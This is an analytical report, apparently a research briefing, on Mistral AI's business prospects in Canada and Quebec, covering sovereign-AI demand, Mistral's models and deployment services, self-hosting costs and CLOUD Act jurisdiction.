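Therrien has also taken over the government's digital staff. *Démantèlement du ministère en Cybersécurité* (Dupont, 2 November 2026) reported, citing Radio-Canada, that the government was dismantling the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology and moving all its staff under the Treasury Board president. The ministry, created in 2022, had more than 2,000 permanent and temporary employees. The Quebec radio station 95.7 KYK, in *Le Québec envoie-t-il un signal de vulnérabilité...* (2026), reported that Therrien's office had confirmed the changes were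 already in force but said they would require an amendment to the law. The ministry therefore seems to have lost its staff before the legislature formally abolished it.

Gilles Bélanger, a former digital minister, and several former managers at the ministry have criticised the decision. Bélanger believes the government will use it to cut jobs. If he is right, some of the officials who discussed uses of AI with Mistral could leave, taking much of what the province learned from the talks. If Therrien keeps most of the staff, the work could continue with little change except in who approves it.

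The reorganisation could help or hurt Mistral. It brings digital projects closer to the people who control the budget, so a project that Therrien supports may move quickly. Sébastien D'Astous, the minister delegate for government efficiency, may well also be interested in tools that automate paperwork. But the Treasury Board's job is to question spending, and after SAAQclic and SIFA it has good reason to be strict with software suppliers.

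### What is left of the June agreement

A change of government does not by itself cancel an agreement with the province, so the one with Mistral presumably remains in place unless it has expired or one side has ended it. But because it is non-binding, the new ministers can let it lapse by holding no more meetings, without owing Mistral anything. The Laval project is more secure because its budget and timetable run well beyond the election.

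Nguyen does not appear to have said publicly whether she will continue with Mistral, or what she thinks of the other AI agreements she inherited. Her silence is weak evidence of her intentions, because by early December she had been in office for just over six weeks, and her officials were moving to a new department for part of that time.

Janiewicz was optimistic in a September interview, which Hemmadi published four days before the election. Ministry officials supported the uses that were then nearly final, but the new government has since broken up their ministry, and its minister no longer holds the post. Janiewicz did not identify those uses, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have survived. Some may have, because the government moved the ministry's employees and did not dismiss them all. Any new uses will have to suit Therrien and Nguyen.

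The new government has some reasons to keep talking to Mistral. The talks probably cost little, and a French company with engineers in Montreal should appeal to the Parti Québécois, which cares a great deal about the French language. The party also wants Quebec to become independent of Canada, and its cabinet includes a minister responsible for achieving this. The government may therefore care less than its predecessor that Cohere is Canadian. But a party that puts Quebec's autonomy first could just as well prefer a Quebec supplier, or want the province's own staff to run open-weight models without a contract with either company.

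The government has another reason to decide soon, because its five-year AI strategy from 2021 ends in 2026. Nguyen will probably have to replace or extend it, and she could then say which of the inherited agreements she wants to keep.

If Quebec buys from Mistral, public records should show the purchase even if neither side announces it. Public bodies publish their calls for tenders and must disclose contracts worth $25,000 or more, so a small pilot could appear in those records months before a minister mentions it.

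## Why do Canadian buyers want alternatives to US suppliers?

Canadian buyers worry about trade disputes with the United States, the reach of US courts, and their dependence on three American cloud companies. In June 2026 they also learned that the US government could switch off a commercial AI model at a few hours' notice. Far more buyers seem to have voiced concern than signed contracts with non-US suppliers.

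### Is demand growing?

Hemmadi wrote in October 2026 that concern about relying too heavily on proprietary US technology had recently boosted Mistral's business. This is hard to confirm for Canada, because the only customer Mistral has named there is a government that has not committed to buying anything.

Demand for AI in general is growing. Statistics Canada (2026) surveyed businesses in April and early May 2026 and found that 19.2% had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, up from 12.2% a year earlier. The federal government had forecast only 14.5% for mid-2026 in its national AI strategy, *Stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle du Canada* (2026).

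About a quarter of the businesses that used AI, or roughly one in twenty of all Canadian businesses, reported using large language models, the kind of AI Mistral sells. Planned use of AI has more than doubled since 2024, but 52.7% of businesses still have no plans to use it, according to *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026).

These figures cover every supplier, so they are only weak evidence of demand for sovereign AI. A company that starts paying for ChatGPT counts as much as one that installs an open-weight model in its own data centre.

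### Trade and politics

Since 2025, US tariffs on Canadian goods have made many Canadians wary of depending on American suppliers. Around the start of July 2026, the United States confirmed that it would not renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which could lead to years of negotiations, according to Geist (2026) in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*. Digital laws are part of the dispute. RBC, a Canadian bank, notes that an American industry association has called Canada's laws on online news and streaming discriminatory.

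Trade disputes affect technology buyers indirectly, since a tariff on steel does not change the price of an AI subscription. A company may fear that the next dispute will include software, and a public body may find it awkward to spend taxpayers' money on American products.

*The vast majority of you support Canadian AI sovereignty* (Butt, 2026) provides some evidence of public opinion. It reports a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Nearly 80% of respondents wanted Canada to put AI sovereignty first even if the United States retaliated on trade. They were split on whether large technology companies should be involved. Subscribers who choose to answer such a survey are not typical Canadians, and they give up nothing by supporting a national policy.

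### The order that switched off Fable 5

The fear of losing access became much more concrete on 12 June 2026, when a US export-control directive ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

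The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. It said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but nobody disputes that the order was real.

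On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day (Sobhan, 2026). Ordinary customers therefore lost Fable for just under three weeks. In July, Geist wrote that Mythos was still limited to organisations the US government had approved.

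Broadly speaking, the United States did cut off access, although the order was aimed at foreigners in general and American customers lost the models too. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Anthropic agreed to give US agencies early access to its future models. Canada's cyber defence agency had been using Anthropic's most advanced model under a programme for trusted partners, so even a close ally had no guarantee of continued access.

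Two days after the order, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who has a commercial interest as the head of Cohere, which sells an alternative, called the order "a massive wake-up call" in BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI in the spotlight*.

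The order strengthens Mistral's case, because customers who run their own copies of a model cannot lose it this way. But Geist, a law professor, thinks Canada cannot outspend the American developers and that many organisations cannot rely on open models alone. He wants Canada to use the trade negotiations to secure access to the best US models, ideally on the same security terms as American firms. A buyer who agrees with him might sign up with Mistral as a backup and keep using Claude or ChatGPT for most work.

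### Foreign courts, prices and lock-in

Many buyers also worry about the CLOUD Act, the US law that lets American authorities demand data that US companies store abroad. Joshua van Es, a policy researcher who works in corporate law, traced the owners of over 700 software products used by Canadian organisations. About 88% of the tools marketed as keeping data in Canada fall under the CLOUD Act, according to McIntyre (2026) in *New data shows just how dependent Canadian businesses are on U.S. tech*. Some customers have probably paid for Canadian storage believing it would keep their data out of reach of US authorities.

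This concern long predates the current trade dispute. Ottawa acknowledged the legal risk in 2018 but kept buying American cloud services, so the risk alone does not seem to have led many buyers to seek alternatives.

Canadian buyers also worry about prices and lock-in. The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a group that campaigns against concentrated markets, estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 85% of Canada's public cloud market, compared with 66% worldwide (CFJC Today, *U.S. big tech holds 85% of Canadian cloud market, report says*, 2026). The group also accused the companies of anti-competitive practices (Global News, 2026). A customer with only three realistic suppliers has less room to negotiate, especially once its software depends on tools that only one of them offers.

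Switching suppliers can mean rewriting software, retraining staff and paying for two systems during the move. Most companies do not think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly in an emergency (Hale, 2026, *Most companies don't think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly*). That finding is not specific to Canada, but there is little reason to expect switching to be easier for Canadian companies.

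Open-weight models can reduce one kind of lock-in, since a customer can move the same model to another data centre. They help less when a customer runs Mistral's model in Microsoft's cloud and connects it to a dozen other Microsoft services. They are not always cheaper, because the customer has to pay for chips and skilled staff even when few people use the system. Of the reasons for seeking alternatives, lower cost has the least Canadian evidence.

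### What Ottawa promises

The federal government published its AI strategy on 4 June 2026, eight days before the order to Anthropic. Under its "build, partner, buy" approach to AI infrastructure, Canada will build important capabilities at home where it can, work with trusted allies, and buy from the market where that makes sense. The main promises that affect sovereignty are below, in Canadian dollars. The government measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, in megawatts (MW).

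| Promise | Size and date | Likely relevance to Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centres, built with private investors | 850 MW by 2030, with room to grow to 2,300 MW | Canadian sites where its models could run |
| Federal investment in AI computing | More than $2 billion | Indirect, through more Canadian capacity |
| Affordable computing for small and medium-sized Canadian firms | An extra $700 million | Some firms could use it to run open-weight models |
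| Growth fund for promising AI companies | $500 million | None, since it is for Canadian companies |
| Federal government as an "anchor customer" for Canadian technology | No sum given | Depends on who counts as Canadian |
| Sovereign Technology Alliance | Launched with Germany in February 2026 | Greater if France joins |

These are large sums, but they would not end Canada's dependence on foreign computing. The government estimates that commercial users could need up to 5,500 MW of AI computing by 2030, and it expects the largest cloud companies to supply a significant part. The promised 850 MW would cover about 15% of that 5,500 MW. In November the government also pledged 500 MW of sovereign AI computing, partly to help smaller start-ups that risked being crowded out, according to Nichols (2026) in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*.

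### Does a French supplier count?

Under its strategy, the government wants AI infrastructure to operate under Canadian control and law, without depending on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. As of August, Mistral's hosted service ran only in Europe and the United States, so it does not meet that standard. A Mistral model running on a Canadian company's servers in Canada might meet it.

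The government prefers Canadian developers of AI models. It warns that dependence on foreign models can give others leverage, especially in government and defence, and presents Cohere as a national asset. But it also backs open-source AI as a way to avoid lock-in and adapt systems to local needs, which suits Mistral. The strategy names France as a partner on AI governance, while Germany is Canada's main partner in the technology alliance. Mistral therefore looks like an acceptable supplier from a friendly country, but without a claim to the support Ottawa reserves for Canadian companies.

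Others view AI sovereignty differently. Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan, who helped design an earlier federal plan for AI computing, want Canada to avoid relying on foreign-controlled models. They suggest either supporting Cohere or developing open-source systems with other middle powers, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada needs data centres and its own cloud for AI sovereignty*. Mistral is foreign-controlled but publishes many of its weights, so it only partly addresses their concern. RBC defines AI sovereignty as freedom from coercion, including the ability to replace a supplier under pressure. By that definition, Mistral can make a Canadian buyer more sovereign just by being a credible alternative.

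Under the Buy Canadian policy, introduced in December 2025, federal departments give priority to Canadian suppliers and, in some evaluations, treat their bids as slightly cheaper than they are. McIntyre reports that a company can qualify as Canadian by having employees, an office and tax obligations in Canada, even if its parent is foreign. Mistral's planned offices could therefore help it win federal contracts.

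The same rule also helps Mistral's rivals Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which already have large Canadian operations. According to *Disguise Canadian?* (Collins, 2026), the federal government described three companies hired to help develop a procurement chatbot as Ottawa-based, although all three are headquartered abroad. The Canadian Shield Institute wants the government to judge companies by where their owners govern and control them. This would remove the advantage for both the American companies and Mistral. In Policy Options, Van Es (2026) has proposed a milder change that would require software vendors seeking federal contracts to disclose their owners, so that officials could see which country's laws applied.

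### What buyers say and what they sign

The research firm IDC surveyed 508 people in Canada, the United States, Britain and Germany who decide on AI purchases at companies with annual revenue of more than US$1 billion. More than half called sovereign AI a priority, but one in three had difficulty describing it. Only 10% of Canadian organisations reported a high awareness of the idea, the lowest share of the four countries, according to BetaKit's *Most Canadian execs say sovereign AI is important* (2026).

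Cohere paid for the survey, and the Canadian sample was probably small. If IDC divided the respondents evenly, about 127 were Canadian. The finding about poor awareness is still fairly believable, because it does not make a company that sells sovereign AI look good. Interested Canadians had commercial reasons as well as political ones. Some 35% gave competitive advantage as their main reason for pursuing sovereign AI, compared with 28% of Americans and 23% of Germans.

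In a KPMG survey, 76% of public servants said their organisation's policy favoured buying AI from Canadian firms whenever possible (Kervin, 2026, *Support for Canadian AI is already part of public-sector policies*). "Whenever possible" gives these organisations a lot of discretion, and under such a policy they could just as easily award a contract to Cohere as to Mistral.

Despite interest in alternatives, the Department of National Defence has doubled its new contracts with US technology giants (Cosh, 2026, *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts With U.S. Tech Giants*). The new contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and their Canadian subsidiaries are worth $67.7 million. One department's purchases cannot represent the whole country, and much of this money may be for ordinary software and cloud services. The contracts are still relevant evidence, because one would expect worries about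 foreign control to be strongest in defence.

Dipto Das, a researcher at the University of Toronto, studied the federal register of AI systems in 2026. According to a summary published by SamSearch, which sells software to government contractors, agencies built about 43% of the systems in-house and got 38% from outside vendors. The summary also gives Microsoft's share as 46%. That cannot be a share of all the systems if vendors supplied only 38%, but it may be Microsoft's share of the vendors' systems. These are shares of systems, not of spending, so a small experiment counts as much as a tool that thousands of people use.

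### Why most buyers stay

The simplest explanation is that American products are good and buyers already have them. Of the tools van Es examined, 63% had US owners and 17% had Canadian ones. He found no Canadian provider in nine common categories of software. A company that dropped every American product would have to find European or Asian suppliers for some kinds of software or do without them.

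Canadian technology companies do not seem to benefit much from national loyalty. Coveo, a Montreal company whose software connects AI models to clients' data, makes only 3% of its revenue in Canada. "I don't want anybody in Canada to buy Coveo because we're Canadian," its executive chair, Louis Têtu, told McIntyre. SOTI, an Ontario software company, said it often had to establish its reputation in the United States before Canadian governments would buy from it. If Canadian buyers show so little preference for their own companies, Mistral should not expect much preference for coming from a friendly country.

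Some experts also think buyers can get enough protection without changing suppliers. Lawrence Zhang, whose view appears in the Policy Options article, argues that contracts and encryption can secure sovereignty without Canadian-owned infrastructure. Encryption works well for stored files when only the customer holds the key. It helps less with an AI model, which normally has to process the unencrypted text of a document to summarise it.

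Market shares are imperfect evidence of what buyers want now, because they partly reflect contracts signed years ago. A bank that decided in June 2026 to look for a new supplier could easily need a year or more to test one, and longer to switch. So the order to Anthropic may have changed more minds than current spending suggests. The new defence contracts are better evidence that the habit of buying from US suppliers persists, though those contracts probably took months to negotiate too.

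Buyers can reduce their reliance on American suppliers without leaving them altogether. *Why organizations are moving past full digital sovereignty* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the consultancy Capgemini found organisations were prioritising control of critical technology over complete independence. Speakers from Microsoft and Cohere, who disagree about much else in this market, both said in September that Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control, according to *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question* (Potter, 2026). A bank, for example, could keep its Microsoft office software and buy a Mistral model to read client files that it considers too sensitive for an American service. That purchase would barely affect the American companies' share of the cloud market, but it could be a substantial contract for Mistral.

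## What does Mistral sell, and how is it put to work?

Mistral sells AI models, software for adapting and running them, computing capacity, and the services of engineers who set everything up inside a customer's organisation. Many of the models are free to download, so customers mostly pay for the software, computing capacity and engineering. At late-2026 prices, an organisation saves money by running Mistral's largest model on its own machines only if it processes enormous amounts of text.

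### Le Chonk and the smaller models

Mistral's home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, carries the slogan "Le Chonk brings the brains". Le Chonk is the nickname of Mistral Large 4, and "chonk" is internet slang for a very fat cat. The nickname grew out of a joke. According to Franzen, people on Reddit and X invented a gigantic Mistral model called Le Chaton Fat in June 2026, with fake test results and a speed of "1,000 meows per second".

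Large 4 takes in text and images and produces text. It processes text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. For each token it uses only 4 of its 128 groups of parameters, plus one group that is always active (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed, so the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). A compressed version needs four GB300s.

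The table compares Mistral's newest general-purpose models. API prices are in US dollars per million tokens, first for the text a customer sends and then for the text the model produces. The price of Large 4 comes from Cornelißen, and the other prices come from ModelIndex.ai's *Pixtral Large 2502 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker's page dated 20 November.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Parameters | Licence for the weights | API price |
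|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 | October | About 1 trillion, 49 billion active | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | $0.70 / $2.10 |
| Medium 3.5 | April | 128 billion, all active | Modified MIT licence | $1.50 / $7.50 |
| Small 4 | March | 119 billion, 6 billion active | Apache 2.0 | $0.15 / $0.60 |

Medium 3.5 costs more to use than Large 4 despite being much smaller, probably because it uses all its parameters for every token. But it needs only four chips, according to LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5*, so it is easier to run in-house. Small 4 is a 242-gigabyte download (Willison, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026). Mistral also offers much smaller models, called Ministral, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It released them in December 2025, also under Apache 2.0 (Mistral, 2025).

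Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and resell a model. Large 4's licence is almost as permissive, except that a company that sells access to AI models as a service, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use of the model. Cornelißen explains that a bank can run the model internally without asking Mistral, and a software company can build it into a product, provided customers don't get unrestricted access to the model itself. That limit is unclear for products that let customers type almost anything.

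Under the exception, a Canadian cloud company that wanted to offer Large 4 from a data centre in Toronto would first need Mistral's permission. A provincial agency that charged hospitals and towns for access might need it too.

Some Mistral models are less open. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* notes that the licence for Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model, rules out commercial use, and that Mistral publishes no weights for Codestral, a programming model, or Embed, a model for searching documents. Buyers have to check the licence of each model they plan to use.

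### Forge, Studio and Vibe

Studio is Mistral's software for building, testing and running AI applications. Its Workflows component lets engineers combine a model's answers with fixed rules in a multi-step process, according to *Mistral AI launches Workflows, a Temporal-powered orchestration engine*. For example, an insurer could have a model summarise each claim and use a fixed rule to send claims above $10,000 to a person.

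Vibe is a ready-made agent for research, programming and everyday office work. It suits customers who want something their staff can use immediately, with less customisation.

Forge, which Mistral launched in March 2026, is for customers who want to change the model itself. It covers every stage of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, said that ordinary fine-tuning "gets you to a proof-of-concept state" but that reaching the performance a customer wants takes more advanced methods (VentureBeat, *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*).

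Salamanca gave three examples. Mistral trained a model to fill in missing text in a public institution's damaged manuscripts, which contained characters that existing models had never seen. It adapted Codestral for Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, to translate old software written in an internal language. It also helped a hedge fund write its own tests and then trained a model to do well on them. The manuscripts are the most convincing case for custom training, since no general model could have learned from them. The hedge fund's results are hard to judge, because a model trained to do well on a test usually will, whether or not it has become more useful.

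Customers who train on their own chips pay Mistral a licence fee for Forge but nothing for computing. They can also pay for help preparing data and for "forward-deployed scientists", researchers who work alongside the customer's team. Salamanca said Mistral sees none of the data in this arrangement. That may be true of the software, but an embedded scientist will often need to see some of the data, so the customer has to decide what to show. At launch, Forge worked only with Mistral's models, though the company planned to support others.

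Customers who don't want to run models on their own premises or in a private cloud can use Mistral's shared API or pay the company to reserve capacity for them, according to Mistral's *Services*. Since August, Mistral has also hosted other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (Mistral), so customers can buy its hosting without using its models. They can also use Large 4 through Microsoft's cloud instead of buying hosting from Mistral.

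### From choosing a task to handing over

Mistral sends customers up to four kinds of staff. Deployment strategists manage the project, applied AI engineers build the application, applied AI scientists adapt the model, and deployment engineers keep the system secure and running. "Forward-deployed engineer" is a loose name for the technical members of these teams. Mistral has published only an outline of its method, but most projects of this kind go through similar steps. For example, an electricity company might want an assistant for its repair crews.

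The strategist begins by asking managers where employees lose time. A good first task comes up often, has answers that people can check, and does little damage when the system makes a mistake. Finding the right page in a maintenance manual fits these criteria, unlike switching equipment on and off. The company should then measure how long crews currently take to find an instruction, because it will need that figure to tell later whether the assistant helped.

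Next the engineers connect the data, which can take longer than setting up the model. The manuals may be spread over several systems, some as poor scans and some in three versions, two of them out of date. Helping customers find the right data is one of the main jobs of Mistral's embedded engineers, according to BusinessGhana's *Mistral bets on build your own AI*. But only the customer's staff can say which version of a manual is correct, so they have to spend considerable time on the project.

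The team also has to choose between retrieval and fine-tuning. For retrieval, the system first cuts the manuals into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a crew member asks about a faulty breaker, the system finds the passages closest to the question and passes them to the model with it. Fine-tuning requires training the model on examples, often thousands of them.

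Retrieval is usually the better way to give a model facts. The company can replace a manual overnight, crews can check the passage behind an answer, and the system can leave out documents a user isn't allowed to read. A fine-tuned model can't reliably do any of this, because it blends what it has learned into its weights. Fine-tuning works better for habits, such as using the company's abbreviations or writing reports in a fixed format. Many systems use both. A customer who wants retrieval entirely on its own premises cannot simply download Mistral's Embed model to make the lists of numbers, so it needs either a contract for Embed or a model from another developer.

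To test the assistant, the engineers collect a few hundred real questions, which they must keep out of the training data, and ask experienced crew members for the right answers. Some of the questions should have no answer in the manuals, to check whether the assistant makes one up, because an invented voltage limit is worse than no answer. A few crews then try the assistant on the job while the others work as before.

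Before the wider launch, deployment engineers link the assistant to the company's login system so that existing access rights still apply. A common shortcut is to give the assistant one account that can open every file. With that setup, a contractor could obtain the plans of a substation just by asking. Agents that can take actions need tighter limits. For example, an agent might be allowed to draft an order for spare parts, but a person has to approve it.

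For as long as the system is in use, someone has to read a sample of answers, follow up complaints and repeat the tests whenever the documents or the model change. API customers must switch models when Mistral retires the one they use. According to ChangeRadar, a site that tracks changes to AI services, Mistral gave about three months' notice that it would retire Medium 3.1 on 31 August 2026, and less than four weeks' notice for some older models. A company that runs its own copy has no such deadlines, but has to install improvements itself. Those improvements can matter for safety. For example, Mistral noticed that Large 4 could help people attack computer systems and plans to tighten the model's safeguards.

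Finally, Mistral's engineers leave and the customer's staff take over. Mistral tells customers "You own the result," but that is of limited use to a company whose employees can't maintain it. Before the engineers go, the customer's staff should be able to add a manual, rerun the tests and restore an earlier version without help. They also need the code, the test questions and any weights the project produced. Mistral has mixed incentives. It can earn more from a customer who keeps needing its engineers, but a customer who never becomes independent may eventually give up on the system.

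### Why embedded engineers are costly to scale

Mistral can serve many more customers with the same model, but each engineer can work closely with only a few at a time. More than 70% of its Singapore team are forward-deployed engineers and scientists, and it plans to double its staff in the region to 200 by 2027, according to Ang. Mistral's first Canadian deployment strategist was expected to spend 30 to 60% of their time travelling to clients, according to Zero G Talent's *Mistral AI's Montreal expansion is quietly building a new class*.

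If each engineer costs Mistral US$250,000 a year, a team of four working on one project for six months costs $500,000. Mistral would have to sell nearly 240 billion tokens to bring in that much from the API alone, even at Large 4's higher price for output. It therefore has to charge for the engineers' time, sell the customer something more expensive, or accept a loss on the first project in the hope of a long relationship.

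Engineers can reduce the cost by reusing their work. After connecting Mistral's software to one bank's document system, they should need less time at a second bank that uses the same system. But the more Mistral tailors its product to each customer, the less it can reuse, and tailoring is a large part of what it sells. A Montreal office with 20 engineers, working in teams of four on six-month projects, could complete about ten projects a year.

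### Identity checks at a bank

Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, suggested automating know-your-customer checks. When a company in Ontario applies for a business account, the bank has to confirm that the company exists, find out who owns or controls 25% or more of it, check identities, and look for names on sanctions lists. An officer may have to read incorporation papers, shareholder registers and passports, perhaps in several languages.

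A system built with Mistral's products could start with OCR 4, a model that reads scanned documents in 170 languages and records where each piece of text appears on the page. Customers can run it on their own machines (Mistral). A language model would then pull out the names and shareholdings and compare them with the application. If the register shows a shareholder missing from the application, the system could show the officer the relevant line and draft an email asking the client to explain.

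Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should do the parts that follow fixed rules, such as calculating indirect ownership. For example, a person who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the applicant has an indirect stake of 30%. Retrieval could supply the bank's current rules, and fine-tuning might help the model sort documents into the bank's own categories, but the officer would still make the decision.

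The French bank BNP Paribas is speeding up this process "from weeks to days", according to Mistral's home page. Mistral gives no figures and does not explain which clients the claim covers, when the timing starts, or whether the bank now misses more problems. Part of the delay in such checks comes from waiting for clients to send documents, so a bank could save days just by asking for everything at once.

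A bank would get better evidence from its own old files. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 files, senior reviewers have found serious problems in 50. The system flags 45 of those, along with 95 of the 950 files that are in order. It has caught 90% of the problems and raised false alarms on 10% of the good files, so it judges 900 files correctly. A system that approved every file would judge 950 correctly but catch no problems. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and the bank should count missed problems and false alarms separately, then compare both with its officers' own results.

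If the system passes, the bank could randomly assign new applications to officers with and without it for a few months. The trial would succeed if officers with the system spent less time on each file, clients waited less, and the bank missed no more problems than before. The total cost per file should also fall, including the engineers' fees and the time officers spend on false alarms. Officers may start to trust the system too much, so the bank should occasionally include files with known errors and check who notices them.

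### When does self-hosting pay?

An API bill grows with use, whereas the cost of running one's own model is mostly fixed. The two options cost the same at this volume:

break-even monthly volume = fixed monthly hosting cost ÷ (API price per token − own running cost per token)

This illustrative calculation uses published API prices and assumed hosting costs. The bank sends four tokens for every one it receives, so Large 4 costs it an average of $0.98 per million tokens through the API. To host the model itself, the bank rents a server with eight B300 chips at $5 per chip per hour, or roughly $30,000 a month, and spends another $20,000 a month on staff to look after it. Costs that grow with use, such as storing records of each request, add $0.10 per million tokens. Hosting therefore saves $0.88 per million tokens before the fixed costs, so the bank would need to use about 57 billion tokens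 a month to recover the $50,000 it spends on the server and staff.

| Case | Average API price per million tokens | Fixed monthly cost | Break-even monthly volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 | $0.98 | $50,000 | 57 billion tokens |
| Large 4 with a second server as backup | $0.98 | $80,000 | 91 billion tokens |
| Large 4 at its original list price | $1.92 | $50,000 | 27 billion tokens |
| Medium 3.5 on half as many chips | $2.70 | $35,000 | 13 billion tokens |

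If one identity check uses 50,000 tokens, the bank would have to process about 1.1 million files a month to break even on running Large 4 itself, far more than it is likely to have. Through the API, each file would cost about five cents, which is very little next to an officer's wages. The bank might still run the model itself to keep clients' documents in-house, but it would be paying extra for that control.

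The result depends heavily on prices. In early October, Mistral listed Large 4 at $1.36 for input and $4.18 for output but was charging half that. At the full price, the break-even volume would be less than half as high. Customers who send the same long instructions with every request pay even less through the API, because Mistral charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently processed.

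The formula also assumes that one server can handle the work. Spread evenly over the month, 57 billion tokens is about 22,000 a second. If the bank's staff use the system only during office hours, the rate rises to about 90,000 a second, which may well require more servers and so raise the break-even volume again.

Self-hosting makes more sense for organisations that use many agents, which can process a lot of text on a single task. According to Cornelißen, Large 4 cost an average of $2.06 per task in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. At that rate, using the API would cost about as much as self-hosting at around 27,000 tasks a month, a number a large company could plausibly reach.

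### Do embedded engineers keep projects from stalling?

Janiewicz told Hemmadi that Mistral's embedded staff help clients avoid getting stuck in "purgatory", where a trial works but never becomes part of normal business. Hemmadi's article also cites *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 MIT Media Lab study by Challapally, Pease, Raskar and Chari that became famous for its claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

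The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They reported that 60% of organisations had looked into an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. By these figures, about one in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. News reports often described the result as "95% of AI pilots fail", but most of that 95% never ran a pilot.

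Paul Roetzer, founder of the Marketing AI Institute, a training and media company, criticised the study for basing a sweeping claim on a small number of interviews and for defining success narrowly. A tool that saves employees an hour a week may never have a visible effect on a company's profits. The study recommends AI agents as a remedy, and NANDA, the research group that produced it, develops technology for connecting agents of that general kind.

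One finding does favour Janiewicz. Projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools that organisations built themselves. But these figures come from interviewees' own accounts, and the researchers acknowledged that other differences between the projects could explain part of the gap. Companies that hire outside help may have larger budgets or clearer goals, for example. The study also did not compare suppliers that embed engineers with suppliers that only sell software, and Janiewicz's claim depends on that comparison.

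The same study found that about 40% of organisations had successfully introduced general-purpose chatbots, eight times the share for task-specific tools. This suggests that the customised systems Mistral sells are more likely to stall than chatbots are. It doesn't show that chatbots are the better investment, because they are much easier to introduce and the researchers thought they mainly helped individual employees.

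The study therefore only weakly supports Janiewicz's claim. Her explanation is plausible, because engineers on site can fix the data and access problems that often delay projects. Mistral could provide much better evidence by publishing how many of its customers' projects were still in use a year after they began, with and without embedded staff.

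## How much control does a Canadian customer gain?

A Canadian customer gains a lot of control if it downloads Mistral's weights and runs them on its own servers, because no supplier then holds its data and no foreign government can switch the model off. It gains much less by using Mistral's API or renting a Mistral model from an American cloud company. A customer that runs the model itself still needs American chips, and it takes over most of the work of keeping the system safe.

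### One agency, three set-ups

Staff at a hypothetical Quebec agency that pays disability benefits want an AI assistant that reads a claimant's file, including the medical reports, and drafts a summary for the officer handling the claim.

The agency could send the files to Mistral's API in Europe. According to Mistral's *Regional inference*, it would have to use a special European address and pay 10% more, because Mistral does not guarantee a location at its default address. The data centres may be in the EU or in countries such as Norway or Switzerland, and Mistral may keep account and billing records elsewhere. The European service cannot store the agency's files or run Mistral's ready-made agents, so the agency would have to build more of the assistant itself. A separate setting, zero data retention, stops Mistral from keeping the text after processing it.

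The agency could instead use a Mistral model through an American cloud company with a data centre in Canada, if the company offers the model there. Under Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), Mistral sees none of the agency's data unless the cloud company passes on a support request that contains some. The cloud company sends the bills and answers the agency's questions.

Or the agency could download an open-weight model and run it in its own building in Quebec City, with its own staff and no contract with Mistral.

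### When a foreign court demands data

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when US authorities make a valid demand, even if the provider keeps the data abroad. According to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Appleton, 2026), the law covers providers that let people send and receive messages and providers that offer storage or computing to the public. An AI service that processes customers' text on its own computers would probably belong to the second group.

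Before a US court can apply the CLOUD Act to a company, it has to find that the company has enough ties to the United States to fall under its jurisdiction, and lawyers differ on how many are enough. *Data sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (2026), a guide by the Canadian law firm BLG, says that a company that Canadians own and manage in Canada is generally out of reach, but that a Canadian subsidiary under an American parent's control may not be. Appleton thinks US courts could also reach Canadian companies that do a lot of business in the United States, such as Shopify, which processes 57% of its transactions there.

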